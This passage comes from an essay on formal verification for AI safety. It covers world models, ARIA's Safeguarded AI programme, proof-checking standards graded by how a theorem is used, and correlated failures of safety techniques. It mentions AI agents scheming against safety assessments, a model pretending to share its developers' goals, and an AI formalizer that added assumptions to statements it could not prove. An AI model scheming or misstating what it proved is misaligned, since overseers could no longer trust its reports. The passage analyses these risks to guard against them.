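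A deeper objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and the speaker would prefer to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Nobody knows enough biology to write the world model for such a proof, and faster proof search wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues more generally that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to get.

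Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Suppose a robot arm must never hit a person. The model can allow people to move in any direction at up to a certain speed, so the proof needs no theory of human behavior. If the arm can always stop in time, it doesn't matter that the model includes movements nobody would make. This works for collisions because a few numbers describe everything relevant. But a model that allowed a molecule to have any effect on the body would rule out every molecule. The disagreement is therefore about which harms people can describe with a model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to let the system do something useful.

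By 2026 the best-known attempt to put the approach into practice had changed direction. ARIA, a British research funding agency, backs the £59 million program, which Dalrymple led at first. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running physical infrastructure, under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities soon.

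In the program's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools. The plan also describes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely and makes cybersecurity the first application. A separate ARIA program page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

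This brings the program closer to using AI to write verified software, which its critics already supported. ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so it isn't an admission that the critics were right about world models. The approach also has its best record in software. In an earlier American military program, verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

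Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the program funds research on helping people examine both. The program also treats the fourth premise as an open problem. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that the proof "actually pertains to the system in question, and not some other ...".

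## Whether safety theory needs a stricter standard

A regulator who asks whether a proof applies to a company's system will also want to know how carefully anyone checked the proof. In ordinary mathematics, nobody may have checked every step. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that referees convince themselves that a paper's methods are strong enough to prove its main results. A stricter standard for safety theory might require a formal proof, and an outside reader's approval of the formal statement, before anyone cites a theorem.

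### Reasons for a stricter standard

The most obvious reason for a stricter standard is that a developer who relies on a false theorem could release a system that does great harm. Even a small chance of that can justify an expensive check. If a review costs $25,000 and the possible loss is $1 billion, the review is worth the money if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least 1 in 40,000. But this calculation applies only to theorems on which a release depends. Most theorems in safety theory are never used that way, and an error in one of them mainly wastes researchers' time, as it would in any other young field.

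An error may also stay hidden until it does damage. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen if AI agents take over more and more of AI safety research. Each generation of agents helps produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate looks good, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the decisive experiment is deploying the agents, which may cause harm before the mistake is corrected.

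*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares this with drug testing. Testing a drug on patients is very informative but can kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on patients.

However, this argument doesn't apply well to proofs. Bowkis and colleagues themselves count proving a mathematical result as a "crisp" task, one with clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. A reader can find a faulty step without deploying anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is optimistic about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and adds that people have judged the correctness of mathematics fairly well even without theorem provers. He worries more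 about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include formalizing safety concepts and writing safety cases.

For a theorem about corrigibility, checking the proof is crisp work, but deciding whether the definition of "corrigible" captures what people want is conceptual. The danger of hidden errors is therefore a strong reason to be strict about definitions and about the step from the theorem to the system. It is a weaker reason to be strict about proofs, because checking a proof exposes its errors.

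Often hardly anyone checks a proof in safety theory, as happened with the false theorem about natural latents. Mathematics in general has this problem too. Gloeckle and colleagues also quote Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, who said that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Safety theory has fewer experts than most fields, but a strict rule for every paper would leave those experts less time for each one. It would make more sense to pay people to read the few theorems that something depends on.

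Bowkis and colleagues also argue that models' errors are harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models make some mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and so do model reviewers. Carlsmith adds that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but may lack it for a model.

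Lean's kernel is a partial answer, because persuasive writing has no effect on it and it rejects a strange mistake as readily as a familiar one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner offer a similar answer for experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy, and used benchmarks rather than a person's impression to judge whether each method worked. In all ten cases, the model trained with the top method also scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But when the agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

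A formal statement resembles that single benchmark. If a model only has to prove the statement, it is under no pressure to be right about anything the statement leaves out. This is a good reason to require formal proofs of model-written theorems on any subject, and to have people spend their time on the statements.

The last reason is that a proof can give a safety argument more confidence than it deserves. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that rely on the same theory of how models behave, each providing evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming, and each paper triples the odds that it isn't. If the developer treats the papers as independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the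 probability is about 1 in 40. The developer's assessment would therefore be badly wrong even if every paper were correct about what follows from the theory.

A stricter standard for proofs wouldn't prevent this mistake and could make it more tempting, because ten papers look even more convincing when they have formal proofs. The remedy is to be strict about how a safety argument combines its premises.

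### Reasons against it

Critics of a stricter standard can point out that the assumptions are usually more likely to be wrong than the proof. If the assumptions have a 30% chance of failing, even a perfect check of the proof adds only a few percentage points to the chance that the whole argument holds. The time might be better spent on the assumptions.

But checking a proof is one of the best ways to find out what the assumptions are. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that formalizes a paper with its author's help. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about estimating how a treatment affects outcomes under extreme conditions, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. A central formula needed a condition on how people came to receive the treatment, and the paper's stated assumptions didn't imply it. The system constructed a case that met every stated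 assumption, in which the formula gave 3/2 and the correct answer was 3/4. The authors kept the formula and added the missing conditions. Before that, anyone deciding whether the formula applied to their data would have had an incomplete list of conditions to check.

Strict rules can also slow down exploratory work. Daniel J. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, estimates that formalizing either of two of his recent papers would take a few months, because the proof libraries lack much of the necessary background. Models have since made this much faster, but in a young theory the definitions may change every week.

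Bernstein replies that early checking can save time. The author already knows how the proof works, and a mistake found early wastes less effort. When he weakens a hypothesis, the computer also rechecks the proof much faster than he could. This is convincing for a theorem whose statement has settled, but less so for one that its author may soon abandon.

A third objection is that a certificate can mislead. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. All 20 projects compiled without `sorry`, but experts found that 21 of the 494 statements did not match the papers. In the worst case, 6 of a paper's 24 statements did not match. After repeatedly failing to prove a statement, the system could add assumptions to it, and at least once it assumed key facts that it should have derived. If people don't read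 such a statement because it has a certificate, they would be better off without the certificate.

This is an argument for more precise certificates. Yanahama and Sannai reserve the term "aligned Lean code" for code that the kernel has accepted and whose statements and definitions a person has checked. Under that rule, the 20 projects would not have qualified when they first compiled, but they might have after two experts examined each paper and the team repaired the mismatches.

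Finally, formal checking may have become so cheap that a special rule is unnecessary. These are some reported costs from 2026:

| Project | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | A textbook of about 500 pages, in one week | About $100,000, or $200 per page |
| *EconCSLib* | 13 research papers, with about 5 more in progress | About $16,000 at list prices |
| *Beyond the Library* (2026) | Competition problems and the main theorems of seven research papers | About $5 per problem |

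The *EconCSLib* figure comes to roughly $1,000 per paper, though its author, Nikhil Garg, used a $200 monthly subscription that he received for free. The textbook's price per page is less impressive beside a 2008 estimate, quoted by Bernstein, that a page of textbook mathematics took a week to formalize and cost $150 at an outsourced wage. Speed has changed the most, since 500 pages at a page a week would have taken one person almost ten years.

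A rule that requires formal proofs will add little if almost every author soon supplies one anyway. But these prices mostly cover the machine's part of the work. Garg's project includes a dashboard where people can confirm that each Lean statement matches the paper, and he reports that they have rarely used it. He says he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of one standard algorithm is right, because he doesn't know Lean well enough. He relies on model reviewers instead and warns that they may not be enough when the stakes are high. A rule for safety theory would be most useful if it covered work that authors are likely to skip, such as checking that the formal statements match the paper.

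### What cryptography and aviation do

Cryptography has high stakes too, but cryptographers often work without proofs. Someone estimating how much computation an attack needs can't ignore a method that works in experiments just because nobody has proved it. Authors decide for themselves which claims need a stronger check.

Bernstein made this choice for a paper on cryptosystems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The field believed that an attacker with many targets gains nothing over an attacker with one. He used a long calculation to show that this belief conflicts with the field's own methods of estimation, but experiments could confirm the calculation only in part. Readers could reasonably have suspected a mistake, so he spent about three and a half weeks on a computer-checked proof. He also wrote four and a half pages comparing the paper's main theorem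 with the formal version, line by line.

He did the same for three other sets of results, spending a few weeks on each. The rest of the work on the four projects took about a year. He did the checks between 2020 and 2023, mostly with the proof assistant HOL Light and without help from language models. His report is good evidence that such checks were practical for authors even then. It is weaker evidence of how many errors they prevent, because he describes only one false lemma, and a reader had found it before he formalized that paper.

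DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has five levels, and LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1* explains that the effort it requires grows with the consequences of a failure. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. EASA recognizes both for use in Europe in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

The supplement doesn't require anyone to prove anything. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides from shortly before its publication, states that developers can use formal methods "as much or as little" as they choose. The rules concern what has to accompany a proof that a developer wants to count as evidence. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the main ones in 2010, while a committee was still drafting the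 supplement:

- A review must show that the formal statement is a conservative version of the informal requirement, so that anything satisfying the first also satisfies the second.
- The developer must verify every assumption that the analysis makes about the software.
- If the proof is about source code, the developer must show that the compiled program keeps the property.
- The developer must still test the compiled program.

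These rules mostly address what a proof does not establish. If developers had been required to meet the third rule before relying on the verified compression library, someone would have had to examine the Lean runtime, which contained the serious bug.

Brown and colleagues also ask whether the requirements are complete, because a proof can't show that one is missing. They count requirements as complete if they specify the correct output for every input condition. Engineers may be able to write such requirements for a flight control program, but nobody can for a general-purpose AI model, so this part of the standard has no direct equivalent in AI safety.

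Evidence that the supplement makes aircraft safer is hard to find. *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, applies three kinds of formal method to one example, a flight guidance system, and shows which certification objectives the results could satisfy. It doesn't compare the number of failures with and without formal methods. Even such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because developers choose when to use the methods.

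### A standard that depends on use

The arguments for strictness are strongest when somebody is about to rely on a theorem, and the arguments against it are strongest when the theorem is still a rough idea. This suggests setting the standard by a theorem's use and not by its subject:

| Use of the theorem | Checks | Rough cost in 2026 | Who should do them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea under exploration | A clear label that the proof is unchecked; extreme cases; a search for counterexamples; a hostile review by a model | Up to $20 and an afternoon | The authors |
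| Published theorem | A formal proof of the main theorem; a comparison of its statement and definitions with the text; for each new definition, an example that should satisfy it and one that shouldn't | About $1,000 for the models and up to a week of an author's time | The authors, with a reader who knows Lean |
| Premise in a deployment decision | Formal proofs of every lemma and constant the argument uses; a recheck with several kernels; evidence for each hypothesis; a list of premises that share an assumption; tests of the finished system | About $25,000 to review the mathematics, and possibly far more to support the hypotheses | People who didn't write the theorem and don't answer to the team that wants the release |

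The costs are estimates. The $20 leaves some margin above the $12 per problem that a single model cost in First Proof's June batch. The $1,000 comes from *EconCSLib*, and the week is based on the time Bernstein spent explaining and comparing the formal statements for one paper. The $25,000 would pay two people for two weeks each at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers. A theorem that needs a lot of new background could cost much more.

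Authors can avoid formalizing missing background by declaring cited results as axioms. *Beyond the Library* recommends this, with a link from each axiom to its source, so that the formal proof covers only what is new in the paper. Bernstein worries that this would lead to more theorems that are called computer-checked but turn out to be wrong. For a published theorem, a visible list of the axioms seems an acceptable compromise. Before a deployment decision, somebody should prove each axiom or explain why it is safe to believe.

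The authors are the right people to check a published theorem because only they know what they meant. In the *PaperFormalizer* case study, the system listed 94 places where it had chosen one reading of the text. It also asked the authors four questions that the text left open, such as whether a constant could depend on the sample size. A model could have guessed the answers, but a wrong guess would have led to a formal proof of something the authors never claimed.

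To decide whether to deploy a system, the developer has to know whether the theorem's "corrigible" is the property that the system needs, and the authors' intentions don't settle that. Outside reviewers are a better choice to judge this than the authors, who have a reason to want people to use their theorem. But no one person is likely to know enough about the proof, the network and the installation. A reader of the UK AI Security Institute note suggests trusting a different expert with each part, but "wouldn't bet the world on it". This approach is weakest where one expert's work depends on another's. For example, a mathematician may approve a theorem about a monitor that sees every action, while an engineer approves a monitor that sees only most of them. At least one reviewer should compare what each expert assumed with what the others established.

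A theorem can also move to a more serious use without anyone deciding that it should, as when researchers cite a rough idea in a paper and a developer later cites that paper. Whoever puts the theorem to the more serious use should therefore make sure that it passes the checks required for that use. Developers might try to avoid the expense of checking a theorem by describing it as background to their decision to release a system. But if they wouldn't release the system were the theorem false, the theorem is a premise of their decision.

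### A false lemma and a misused theorem

In March 2022 Bernstein posted a paper about an algorithm that corrects errors in encoded messages and is used in cryptography. His experiments suggested that an extra check on the algorithm's output never rejected anything, and he added a theorem that the check was redundant. That August another researcher, Hovav Shacham, asked him how he had obtained one step in the proof. The step depended on a false lemma that Bernstein had not tested. He then found a longer proof of a more general theorem and verified it in the summer of 2023, which took 15 days in Lean and 12 in HOL Light.

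The graded standard handles this case well. Bernstein writes that the lemma was "easily disproven", so a search for counterexamples would probably have shown that it was false in an afternoon. If the search had missed the error, a formal proof before publication would have caught it and taken him about two weeks. Neither check would have prevented the discovery, which came from his experiments. He published the theorem but recommended that programmers keep the extra check in case the reasoning behind the theorem contained a mistake. The standard is meant to enforce this distinction between publishing a result and relying on it.

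The natural latents theorem is a harder test because it was false, so no check could have produced a valid proof. A rule against sharing unformalized proofs would have kept it from the two readers who found the flaw, and might have delayed the true theorem that followed. Under the graded standard, the authors could have posted the false theorem on the same day, with its proof labeled as unchecked. The next day they posted a proof of the main conjecture, which would have needed the same label because it used the theorem. They would then have had a reason to keep the $500 prize open.

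Checking a theorem's proof does not prevent people from applying the theorem where its assumptions are false. Lean can easily verify that the probability of independent events all happening is the product of their probabilities. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider a developer who has ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time and is enough by itself when it works. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide.

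Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques would make the true risk about 100 million times the developer's figure.

The multiplication theorem passes every check in the table's first two rows. Only the third row requires evidence for the independence hypothesis and a list of the assumptions that premises share. Reviewers could still miss the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, human reviewers share biases too. A developer who can't show that the failures are independent should use a weaker theorem, that the chance of all ten failing is at most the chance that a particular one fails. This gives a limit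 of 10%, however the failures are related.
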